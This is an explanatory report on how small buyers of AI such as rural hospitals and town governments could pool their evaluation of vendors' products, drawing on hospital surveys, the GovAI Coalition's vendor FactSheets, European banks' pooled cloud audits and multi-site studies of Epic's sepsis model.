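# Shared evaluation bodies for small buyers of AI

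## Small buyers of AI and the idea of a shared evaluation body

A shared evaluation body is an organization that gathers evidence about AI products on behalf of many organizations that use them. It would mainly serve small users such as rural hospitals, school districts and town governments. These users buy AI systems from much larger companies, usually on the seller's standard terms, and few employ anyone who could test the product first. A shared body would question the sellers, run or commission tests, and perhaps bargain over the results, and its members would split the cost.

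### One hospital and one tool

Artesia General Hospital, in southeastern New Mexico, has 25 beds and several outlying clinics. Its doctors use Microsoft Dragon Copilot, a program that records and transcribes conversations between doctor and patient, then drafts the note for the patient's record. Peter Jewell, a family physician there who sees 20 to 25 patients a day, told Searchlight New Mexico that the tool lets him watch his patients instead of a screen, and that he now usually leaves by 5:30 rather than 7 or later. The hospital's physicians report spending 50 to 75 percent less time on documentation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Listening, Not Typing*. Jewell catches and fixes mistakes, typically in doctors' names or in the terms that billing codes require.

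These reports from daily users are encouraging, but they leave the error rate unknown. To find out how often a draft omits an allergy or adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, the hospital would need someone to compare drafts with recordings. If one draft in 200 contained a serious error (a hypothetical figure), a reviewer would have to check about 600 drafts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of 600 drafts containing none is 0.995 to the power of 600, or roughly 0.05. That is five or six weeks of Jewell's visits. At ten minutes a draft, a clinician would need 100 hours to check them all, and would have to start again after a major software update.

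So the hospital would need recordings and verified notes from its own patients, including those who speak little English. It would need staff who can design a fair comparison, clinicians with time to work on it, and money to pay for that time. It would also need the vendor's permission to run tests and publish or share the results, and notice when the product changes.

Access is difficult partly because several companies are involved in the product. A *model maker*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a general-purpose model. A *vendor* builds a product on that model and sells it to a *deployer*, the organization that uses it. Here Microsoft is the vendor and Artesia is the deployer. Microsoft's technical documentation describes a large language model that drafts the notes, and content filters from the Azure OpenAI Service, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Another company, TruBridge,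 supplies the electronic health record in which Artesia's doctors use the tool. A change by any of these companies could alter the notes that Jewell signs, and a hospital in Artesia's position would not normally have a contract with the model maker.

The vendor's terms leave most of the checking to the deployer. Microsoft tells customers that Dragon Copilot is not a medical device and that the accuracy and reliability of its output may vary and are not guaranteed. The problem is common enough that the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition of more than 480 health organizations, has written a manual on it, the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The risks it lists include supply chains of subcontractors and open-source parts that hospitals cannot see into, one-sided contracts, and vendors who refuse to sign a hospital's own agreement on handling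 patient data.

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of work, which vary widely in cost. It begins with the vendor's answers about what data the model was trained on, where patient data goes, and what weaknesses the company already knows about. These answers cost little to collect but are only as reliable as the vendor is candid. Next come tests before purchase, ideally on the deployer's own data and in its own workflow, which is called *local validation*. The deployer then has to monitor the tool after it is deployed, because patients, staff habits and the model itself all change. This monitoring is expensive because it continues for as long as the tool is in use.

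### What a shared body would do

A shared evaluation body could take over any part of this work. The simplest kind shares only questions for vendors, as the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies, does with its standard questionnaire. A more ambitious body could test a product once on data from several members, so that each doesn't have to repeat the test. It could also negotiate contract terms that a single small buyer would never get, such as a right to test or advance notice of a new model version. And it could monitor products by collecting error reports from its members. A fault that appears once a year at one hospital would appear about once a week across fifty, so the body could spot a pattern that no single hospital would see.

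Regulators and certifiers do similar work to a shared evaluation body. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market for everyone, whereas a shared body has only the authority its members give it. Regulators also do not cover every product. For example, the Health Sector Coordinating Council classes note-taking tools like Artesia's as outside FDA regulation. Unlike a shared body, which works for the buyers, a certifier hired by vendors has the vendor as its customer. It may run excellent tests, but the vendor chooses when to apply and can switch to another certifier.

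Buying groups represent buyers, at least nominally. Hospitals have long bought supplies through group purchasing organizations, which negotiate contracts for many members together. But a group that negotiates only price can get a good discount on a product without learning whether it works. The group becomes an evaluation body when it also collects evidence and uses that evidence in choosing which products to recommend.

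A consortium convened by a vendor is the hardest case to tell apart from a shared evaluation body, since it may give small buyers useful help at no charge. Microsoft sponsored the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a published discussion among rural hospital leaders that included a Microsoft director, who described the company's work with hospitals on AI governance. Much of the advice is sound, such as pressing vendors on their claims, running a pilot before buying widely, and rechecking every tool once a year. But a hospital should not expect a seller to pay for a comparison that its own product might lose. Some organizations also mix these roles. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit that planned and then dropped a national network of testing laboratories, has had both hospitals and technology companies as members.

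The case for shared evaluation bodies rests on four premises:

1. Small deployers cannot adequately evaluate AI products alone.
2. A shared body can get the information it needs, and its test results hold for its members.
3. Its findings change what vendors do.
4. It stays loyal to its members.

The premise that the body is loyal to its members matters most. If vendors ignore its findings, members still learn which products to avoid. If its tests do not carry over from one member to another, it can still ask good questions and negotiate good terms. But members who trust a shared body stop checking for themselves, so a body that favored vendors could leave them less protected than before they joined.

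### Can small buyers evaluate alone?

The best evidence on the first premise comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, programs that estimate, for example, which inpatients will deteriorate or who will miss an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Healthcare Dive reported that the question concerned tests on data from the hospital or its health system, and that hospitals were more likely to run them if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system.

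A year later, 82 percent of hospitals using predictive models had checked at least a few of them for accuracy, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The share that had checked most or all of their models had risen from 63 to 71 percent.

| Hospitals that evaluated most or all of their predictive models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
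|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Hospital size matters less here than system membership. The gap on accuracy is 9 points between the smallest and largest hospitals, but 35 points between independent hospitals and system members, up from 22 a year earlier. One plausible explanation is that a 40-bed hospital in a large system can call on the system's analysts, while an independent hospital of the same size has only its own IT staff. If so, system membership is already a form of pooling, and unaffiliated buyers most need a shared body.

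The comparison has weaknesses. Hospitals reported on themselves, and 15 percent of those using predictive models did not know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy. The survey counted evaluations on data from "your hospital or health system", so a system member could answer yes because of a test at a sister hospital with quite different patients. Only 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive models, compared with 86 percent of system members, so the figures for independents probably come from fewer than 200 hospitals. The 35-point gap is too wide for these problems to explain entirely, but they make its exact size unreliable.

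All of these figures concern predictive models, and hospitals have since moved on to generative tools like the one in Artesia. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 73 percent used note-taking tools. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85 percent got at least some of it from a third party, meaning someone other than the hospital itself or the company behind its records system. Critical access hospitals, the small and mostly remote hospitals that get special treatment under Medicare, still lagged in predictive AI. The paper found no statistically significant difference in their use of generative AI after adjusting for other hospital characteristics.

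Richwine and her coauthors do not report how many of these hospitals tested what they bought, but an earlier paper by the same three researchers offers indirect evidence. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) looked at hospitals that used predictive models but did not routinely test them for accuracy or bias or monitor them after launch. In 2024, 28 percent of those hospitals were already using generative AI inside their records systems. They might still evaluate the new tools carefully, but they would be starting without an established routine for doing so.

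Federal funding is now bringing more AI tools to the hospitals least equipped to evaluate them. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that many states are spending part of the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural providers. Several reports, however, have found little evidence that AI improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas.

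In early 2025 Brian Anderson, who leads CHAI, spoke with "one of the best resourced hospitals in the country", which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The account is second-hand, and Anderson told the story to explain why CHAI had turned from testing products before purchase to helping hospitals manage them afterwards. Anderson did not name the hospital or break down the sum, so the figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Even a tenth of it would pay for a nurse or two at a small hospital like Artesia.

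Other accounts support this. At Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centers in the Midwest, a governance committee reviews each new AI product before the system's own data analysts validate it. In late 2024, David Newman, a chief medical officer there, described this process in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* as extremely resource-intensive and still dependent on outside studies. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no American health system able to do the validation that AI needs. A market-research survey reported by Advisory Board (2025) found that large health systems had set aside a median of 6.8 percent of their technology quality or safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 2.3 percent at small hospitals. This is weaker evidence than the national survey, but one would expect small hospitals to set aside a smaller share of their smaller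 budgets.

A small hospital could avoid almost all of the expense by waiting to see what a large, well-staffed hospital buys and then buying the same. This should at least screen out products that fail badly. Amy McDaniel, who runs the independent Iowa Specialty Hospital, described a more organized version in the American Hospital Association discussion. Her hospital has a formal link with the University of Iowa through a program that lets small hospitals use a larger institution's records system, and it benefits from the university's vetting of vendors.

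The first limit of copying is that a purchase does not prove that anyone tested the product. More than 90 percent of health systems have deployed AI from outside companies, but only 44 percent have a dedicated platform for testing it before rollout, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. The percentages are rough because they come from UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), which surveyed just over two dozen health system leaders. They are consistent with the national data, in which about a quarter of system hospitals had not checked most of their predictive models for accuracy. A small hospital that follows a large one may be copying a choice based on a sales presentation. Some larger buyers are more careful. McLeod Health, a regional system in South Carolina, ran a pilot in several phases, according to Frost's *Selecting, Scaling,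 and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*. But an outsider who knows only which product a hospital bought cannot tell whether the hospital tested it first.

A good test at a large hospital may also not show how well a tool will work at a small one. Andrea Cooley, of the University of Texas at Tyler School of Medicine, told the rural leaders that "we can't simply copy what large centers do", because needs and resources differ. Patients and the surrounding software differ too. About half of American hospitals keep their records in Epic, and a tool that works smoothly there may behave differently inside TruBridge. A small hospital that buys the same tool also doesn't get the large hospital's oversight. If the large hospital's analysts notice that the tool has got worse after an update, the small hospital may not hear about it.

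Some products have no large buyer for small buyers to copy. Laura Kreofsky, the Microsoft director in the discussion, said the new federal money had "suddenly made every vendor interested in rural markets". Tools built for rural markets will reach small hospitals first.

The first premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than its wording suggests. A small unaffiliated hospital can question a vendor, try a product for a month and correct the errors its doctors notice, but it cannot realistically measure rare errors, compare several products or monitor them all as they change. The evidence covers only hospitals, though school districts and town governments probably face the same limits. Copying a larger institution's choice of product fills part of the gap, and it works best when that institution also shares its findings, as the University of Iowa appears to do. This is already shared evaluation,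 but the larger institution sets the terms. Aaron Grigg, a physician at Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon, which also gets its records system from a larger host, said in the same discussion that the host sometimes deploys tools without asking for the hospital's input and must approve some of the tools the hospital wants.

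## Getting information from vendors: shared questionnaires and pooled audits

A shared evaluation body can learn about a product by asking the vendor or by examining the product itself. Asking relies on *disclosure*, where the vendor decides what to reveal and the body takes the answers largely on trust. Examining the product requires *access*, such as permission to run tests, read internal records or visit a data center. American local governments have already organized disclosure on a large scale. The most developed example of access comes from European banks, which jointly audit the companies that host their computer systems.

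### The GovAI Coalition and its FactSheet

In 2023, staff of the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, but the companies hesitated to answer. Staff in other governments reported the same problem, so San José called a meeting in the first week of November 2023. About 50 agencies attended, according to the GovAI Coalition, the network that grew out of the meeting.

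*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) gives an example of a problem these agencies faced. When one agency was comparing bids for translation software, a vendor refused to reveal how accurate its product was because the figure was proprietary. Doty works for San José, so the account is sympathetic to the agency, and the paper names neither the agency nor the vendor. The vendor's excuse is weak because the figure is hard to keep secret once the product is on sale. Anyone who buys the software can measure its accuracy by giving it text to translate.

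The GovAI Coalition's remedy was to have every agency ask vendors the same questions. A vendor that fills in the coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* answers 23 open-ended questions. It describes the data it used to train the system and whether it obtained that data legally, the conditions under which it tested the system, how well the system currently performs, and when it performs badly. Small buyers have the most to gain from two of the less obvious questions. One is whether a customer can stay on the current model when the vendor releases a new one. The other is whether the agency may read any study of the product's accuracy or bias, including its methods and results.

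Alongside the FactSheet, the coalition drafted a standard vendor agreement, which an agency can attach to its contract. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the agreement has ten provisions, on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The vendor must also supply a FactSheet and keep it up to date. A vendor that lied on the form could therefore be in breach of contract. But the agreement does nothing about vague answers, because no court will find that a vendor breached its contract by calling its training data "diverse".

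Polsky and Doty wrote that any vendor contracting with a coalition member would have to meet these standards. But the guide lets each agency's lawyers and buyers customize the agreement, so a member that badly wants a product can drop the audit provision if the vendor objects.

The coalition grew to more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn it from a city project into an independent nonprofit. Government Technology, which hosts the coalition's annual summit, reported in *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* that the change would take about nine months, with another organization acting as fiscal sponsor in the meantime. Government officials will still make up the board, but no city will have a reserved seat. A $150,000 grant from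 the Packard Foundation is paying for the transition. Macasero writes in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition then plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorships. The sponsors could include vendors that fill in the coalition's forms.

### What vendors put on the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the FactSheet by studying 39 that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in all. The number of forms is a little disappointing, since the coalition had set a target of 200 by March 2025, but other vendors may have sent forms directly to agencies that asked for them.

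Two of the researchers scored the answers independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a three-level rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. On performance, for example, a vendor gets a 1 for reassurance without specifics, such as "high accuracy" in internal tests. It gets a 2 for reporting a result without explaining the method. To get a 3, it must give the method, the results, who ran the test and when the vendor tests again.

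Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting a 3. On training data, 22 got a 1, including one that wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Scores for evaluation were about as low, and no vendor got a 3 for its performance metrics. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Other vendors reported a bare figure, such as 90 percent accuracy in internal testing, and no vendor reported a test on public data that an outsider could repeat.

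Several vendors answered the performance question with business results instead. One claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. Like the time savings that Artesia's doctors reported, this figure doesn't measure the error rate.

The coalition did little to correct this. Its internal review mainly checked that forms were complete and left each agency to judge whether the answers were accurate or technically adequate. A town clerk who finds a product in the coalition's registry could easily assume that someone has vetted it.

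The study probably makes vendors as a group look better than they are, because these 39 had volunteered for a program that promotes openness. The rubric was not designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which questions matched which criteria, and other people might have scored some answers differently. All nine vendor interviewees came from companies with at most 200 employees, and large vendors such as Microsoft may have different reasons for withholding information.

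Vendors' main worry was that competitors would read their answers. Public agencies have to release many of their documents on request, and the GovAI Coalition's earlier form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning that vendors' answers might become public. One vendor told the researchers that its methods were its "edge" and that it would not want to put them on the form. Vendors also saw the registry as a place to advertise to customers, where a frank account of a product's weaknesses would put them at a disadvantage, especially if competitors didn't provide one.

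Another reason was that many of these companies lacked the information, because they build on a larger company's model and have never seen the data that went into it. One said that "everyone is using GPT", and several suggested that the form should let them pick the underlying model from a list.

These reasons justify some of the gaps, but not the missing performance results. A company that rents a model can't describe the model's training data, and a company that has spent a year refining its prompts has good reason to keep them private. But a vendor can test its own product whoever made the model inside it, and an error rate gives a competitor almost no help in copying the product. The simplest explanations for the missing results are that the vendor hasn't measured its error rate, or that it has and is unhappy with the result.

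Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still useful as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, for example, an agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. One agency official recalled a vendor that answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition to combine the form with audits, pilots and testing, and not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They also suggest helping agencies tell each other about products they have bought.

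This is a fair defense of the form, but the form helps large agencies more than small ones. San José has staff who specialize in AI and privacy and can follow up on a poor answer. A town with one IT employee can't hold long conversations with a dozen vendors, and the researchers found that agencies often lacked the expertise to interpret detailed answers. It would make more sense for the shared body to talk to each vendor once for everyone and pass on what it learned.

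The body could also ask narrower questions. A vendor can answer "What are the performance metrics?" in general terms, but it would find it harder to be vague if asked how many sentences it had checked in its latest translation test, how many contained an error that changed the meaning, and who did the checking. Keeping the answers confidential would also help. Public-records laws generally bind agencies rather than private nonprofits, so the coalition's new status might eventually let it hold answers that a city could not keep private. That would work only if member agencies could consult the answers without taking copies, and it would give up the benefit of letting journalists and residents read them.

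Health care has its own disclosure forms. CHAI publishes a model card, a standard product summary that the developer fills in, and the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health care organizations, issued a disclosure framework in 2026. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that the problems they found would also affect model cards, because vendors choose what to include in those too. Private hospitals have an advantage over cities because they are mostly outside public-records laws, so a vendor can tell them things under a confidentiality agreement that it would not write on a city's form.

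### Getting permission to test

To check a vendor's answers, a customer usually needs the vendor's agreement. An *audit clause* is a contract term that lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's systems and records. Its value depends on what the auditor may see, how much notice the vendor gets, who pays, and who may read the report. The *Procurement Language Generator*, a set of template terms for buying algorithms, recommends auditors who have access to technical resources inside the vendor's systems, are paid by the buyer so that they don't depend on the company they are checking, and sign a non-disclosure agreement to protect the vendor's trade secrets.

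Audit rights seem to be rare in public contracts. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. About 77 percent were standard boilerplate. Transparency provisions, which include both audit rights and duties to report, were the most common substantive kind, but they made up only 5.3 percent of the total, or roughly 200. That is slightly less than one per contract on average, and some require only a periodic report from the vendor.

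An audit clause also binds only the company that signs it, which is seldom the model maker. The US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, tried to address this with a draft clause in early 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), contractors would be responsible for the compliance of any AI company whose system they used, even if their only link to it was a standard commercial agreement. Contractors objected in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), calling the clause overly broad and warning that it might discourage them from using AI at all.

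Polsky and Doty put the federal government's purchases of goods and services at nearly $700 billion a year. If a buyer that large meets this much resistance, a group of rural hospitals should be modest in its demands. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, also warns that unrealistic terms can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

The contract may also restrict what a customer does with its findings. In the 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt helped publish tests in which Oracle's database performed poorly, and Oracle began to bar customers from publishing such tests without its permission. Other software companies adopted similar terms, which lawyers still call DeWitt clauses. An ordinary confidentiality clause can also hamper a shared body, because it may prevent one hospital from telling another what it found. The body can manage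 without the right to publish its results, but the contract should explicitly allow it to share them with all its members, including those that join later.

Even when a hospital and a vendor both want to test a product, the hospital can't hand over its patients' records and the vendor won't hand over its model. One solution is a secure testing environment, a computer system that neither side fully controls. For example, if the product predicts which inpatients will deteriorate, the hospital loads past records, including what happened to each patient, and the vendor loads its model in encrypted form. A program that both sides have inspected runs the model on the records, compares its predictions with the outcomes, and releases only the totals, such as how many deteriorating patients the model missed. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory during the calculation, so that even the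 machine's operator can't read them. A shared body could build such an environment once and let its members load their records in turn.

This approach suits a compact predictive model that the vendor owns much better than a tool like Dragon Copilot, which Microsoft runs in its own cloud. A vendor that rents its model from another company has no model to load. But an evaluator can test these tools from the outside. Actors could perform 100 scripted consultations, each containing 20 facts that belong in the note. The evaluator would then count how many of the 2,000 facts the tool left out or got wrong, and how many facts it invented. The test would expose no patient's data, and the vendor would reveal nothing that an ordinary customer doesn't see. Actors reading from a script probably speak more clearly than patients do, so the tool would look better than it is. The evaluator could still compare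 two products fairly by playing the same recordings to both.

### How European banks audit cloud companies together

Banks and insurers in the European Union have stronger rights of access than American public agencies because financial regulation requires them. A bank that moves its payment system to a cloud company remains responsible for it, and its supervisor expects the bank to check it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. They require contracts for critical or important functions to give the bank full access to the provider's relevant premises and an unrestricted right to inspect and audit. Certificates from the provider can help, but the bank should not rely on them alone over time. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025,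 makes similar audit rights for technology services legally binding.

The EBA guidelines also let banks use *pooled audits*, in which several customers of one provider audit it together or appoint an auditor to do so. *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, a submission to an earlier consultation, pointed out that small and medium-sized institutions in some countries already pooled their resources to appoint an outside auditor. A group therefore does not need a large bank to use this method.

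The leading example is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a nonprofit association of European financial institutions. It had 39 members in 2021, according to Urbas (2021), who worked for Google Cloud. Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, is one of the companies behind the idea. Deutsche Börse Group's slides, *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, list agreeing on and enforcing unrestricted audit rights among the main difficulties of moving regulated work to the cloud. They present the group as a way for institutions to exercise those rights together.

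BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, a webinar with staff of Commerzbank, describes how members first agree on the scope and method of an audit and on how to share the cost. They then send in auditors, who work from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a published checklist of security measures. The group's 2024 audit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, ran from February to December, with all the fieldwork done on site at two locations in Europe and North America. It covered far more than any vendor reveals on a FactSheet. AWS reports that the auditors looked at how it protects customers' data, detects and responds to security incidents, limits the powers of privileged users, manages changes to its systems and oversees its own suppliers.

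The arrangement has lasted. The 2023 audit was the fifth in a row for AWS, and Google's 2020 audit was entirely remote because of the pandemic. Pooling also seems to save money. The Chartered IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum*, a record of an internal auditors' meeting, mentions a pilot audit of Google that covered everything planned at a significantly lower cost than separate audits. The European Cloud User Coalition, another group of financial institutions, calls the joint audits highly efficient on its *About us* page. These are the views of people involved in such audits or keen on them, but the saving is easy to believe, because 39 companies that need to know whether the same building is secure can share one inspection.

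Pooling has not ended the repetition, however. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, complains in a 2026 post, *Common Cloud Controls*, that different teams still ask cloud companies the same questions in different formats. FINOS is promoting its own solution, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

Much less is known about what the auditors found. AWS announced that it had "successfully" completed the 2024 audit, but its announcement contains no findings, and "successfully" may mean only that the auditors finished on time. Members presumably get the findings in confidence. That is reasonable for a report on security weaknesses, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the audits uncover serious faults or whether the companies then fix them. According to the consultation response, the scope and method of a pooled audit are for the institutions and the cloud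 provider to agree on, so the provider also has some influence over what the auditors examine.

These audits cover security and management, so an auditor can establish who is able to open a patient's file on AWS without learning whether a program that runs there writes accurate notes. A body for AI buyers could copy the way the banks organize, share costs and handle confidential findings, but it would need to develop its own tests. It would also have to deal with a longer chain of companies. The European Banking Federation's *Cloud auditing* concentrates on cases where the financial institution has its own contract with the cloud provider, and a small hospital has no such contract with a model maker.

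### What a small deployer could obtain without a legal right

The banks' success depended on each of the 39 members being able to demand its own audit, a power that most small deployers lack. A cloud company that refused a joint audit would have faced up to 39 separate ones, so pooling benefited the provider as well as the banks. A vendor that sells to 39 small American hospitals will probably face no audit at all if it refuses a joint one.

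American health privacy law does not require vendors to open their records to the hospitals they serve. A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must sign an agreement to protect them, but the agreement only has to give the government access to the relevant records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits by that customer or by an auditor the customer appoints. A village school has the same right as a bank, but the right covers data protection, not the quality of the product. The Dutch schools and ministries that negotiated with Microsoft over Copilot therefore started from a stronger legal position than a hospital in New Mexico would.

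The banks' logic does apply to questionnaires. A vendor that sells to hundreds of agencies may have to answer hundreds of overlapping questionnaires, and Polsky and Doty argue that a single FactSheet saves it time. A shared body can therefore promise vendors that its members will accept one thorough set of answers in place of their own forms, and ask in return that the answers include real test results. This bargain works only if the members stop sending their own questionnaires.

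An American shared body could also ask for things that take the vendor little effort to provide. Many vendors already have reports from outside security auditors and will show them to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The reports don't cover accuracy, but they save the body from having to investigate security itself. The vendor may also have run its own accuracy tests, and the body could ask for the full results instead of the headline figure. It could also ask for advance notice of new model versions, since the vendor already knows the dates.

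How much a vendor will concede beyond this depends on how much it wants the buyers' business. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed small companies that were eager for public customers, and several welcomed stricter evaluation as a way to stand out. One vendor said that, in its experience, companies that shared more with state and local governments got better opportunities. Such a company might well let a shared body test its product in return for access to several hundred potential buyers. Microsoft has much less to gain from a few dozen rural hospitals, and they probably could not inspect its internal systems.

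With a vendor of that size, testing from the outside is the realistic option. It requires an ordinary account and a contract that doesn't forbid testing or sharing the results. The work is also manageable for a group. If fifty hospitals share the 100 hours of checking that Artesia would need for its draft notes, each does two hours.

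## Whether a shared test predicts performance at a member's own site

Splitting 100 hours of checking among fifty hospitals makes sense only if the result applies to all fifty. A note-taking tool that leaves out few facts at the hospital that tested it may leave out many more at one where patients speak softly, mix Spanish with English or bring a relative who answers for them. Similarly, a translation program that works well for one city's Spanish speakers may work poorly for another city's Hmong speakers.

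Sites differ in their data, working practices and software settings, as well as their people. A model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate has less data to work with if nurses record blood pressure every four hours instead of every hour. Its warning is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. Each customer also chooses settings, such as the score that triggers an alert, and two customers may be running different versions of a product under the same name.

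### How much results vary between sites

The best-documented example is a model from Epic, the records company, that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released it in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers then tested it on their own patients and got AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so the lowest result was slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that results for several of Epic's models also varied widely and were lower than the company's own.

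One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed the criticisms of the method and lets each customer *fine-tune* the model, which means adjusting it using records of the customer's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. Of those visits, 7,401 met the criteria for sepsis.

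| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were a fair guide to the average, though perhaps slightly low, but a poor guide to the range. The second row of the table would matter more to a hospital setting the model up. If a shared body had tested the model only at Emory and advised its members to send an alert at a score of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and possibly far fewer, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent.

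A model can also do well on one measure and less well on another at the same site. The sepsis model was best at separating septic from non-septic patients at MetroHealth, a safety net hospital in Cleveland. But its alerts were more likely to be right in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a long, complicated stay. This would explain why it did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from hospitals that take the most complex cases. Workflow also affected performance. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back, and 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria in that window, compared with about 10 percent at Emory. A hospital with a slow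 laboratory therefore gets less from the same model, regardless of its patients.

Even these careful results may not apply to small hospitals. All four health systems are large, and each fine-tuned the model before using it, so the study describes four customized versions. A hospital with 40 cases a year has much less data for fine-tuning.

Settings alone can produce even wider differences. Most American hospitals buy a database of drug rules that triggers warnings about dangerous orders, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys hospitals on safety each year, offers them a test of these warnings. Doctors or other prescribers enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's real records system, order a list of drugs for them, and note which unsafe orders bring up a warning.

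In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Medi-Span, one of the databases, with every alert switched on. The database caught 94 percent of the unsafe orders. Hospitals using it in 2018 caught 65.7 percent on average, ranging from 24.2 to 100 percent. The gap was widest for drugs that are risky at the patient's age, where the database caught every unsafe order and the average hospital caught 22 percent. But local changes sometimes helped. When a doctor ordered a drug by the wrong route, such as injection into the spine, the database alone caught half the errors, while hospitals caught 95 percent on average.

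Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and would naturally prefer to blame its customers' settings. A perfect score is also not the right goal for every hospital, because the score counts only unsafe orders caught, and doctors learn to ignore a system that interrupts them all day. A hospital may therefore have good reasons to turn some alerts off, though it is hard to think of one that justifies a score of 24 percent.

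The choice of records system explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation among these hospitals. It seems to have mattered somewhat more in the past. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* found that between 2009 and 2018 hospitals' average scores ranged from 53 to 67 percent depending on who made their system. Scores can vary much more within a single chain. Co and colleagues cite a preliminary comparison from 2024 in which 16 hospitals in one health system scored from 26 to 89 percent, although they used the same records software and drug database. This variation is a reason for caution about the national survey of predictive models, in which a hospital could count a test at a sister hospital as its own.

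AI products probably vary at least as much between sites as drug warnings do. Drug warnings follow fixed rules, while AI products depend on local data as well as local settings.

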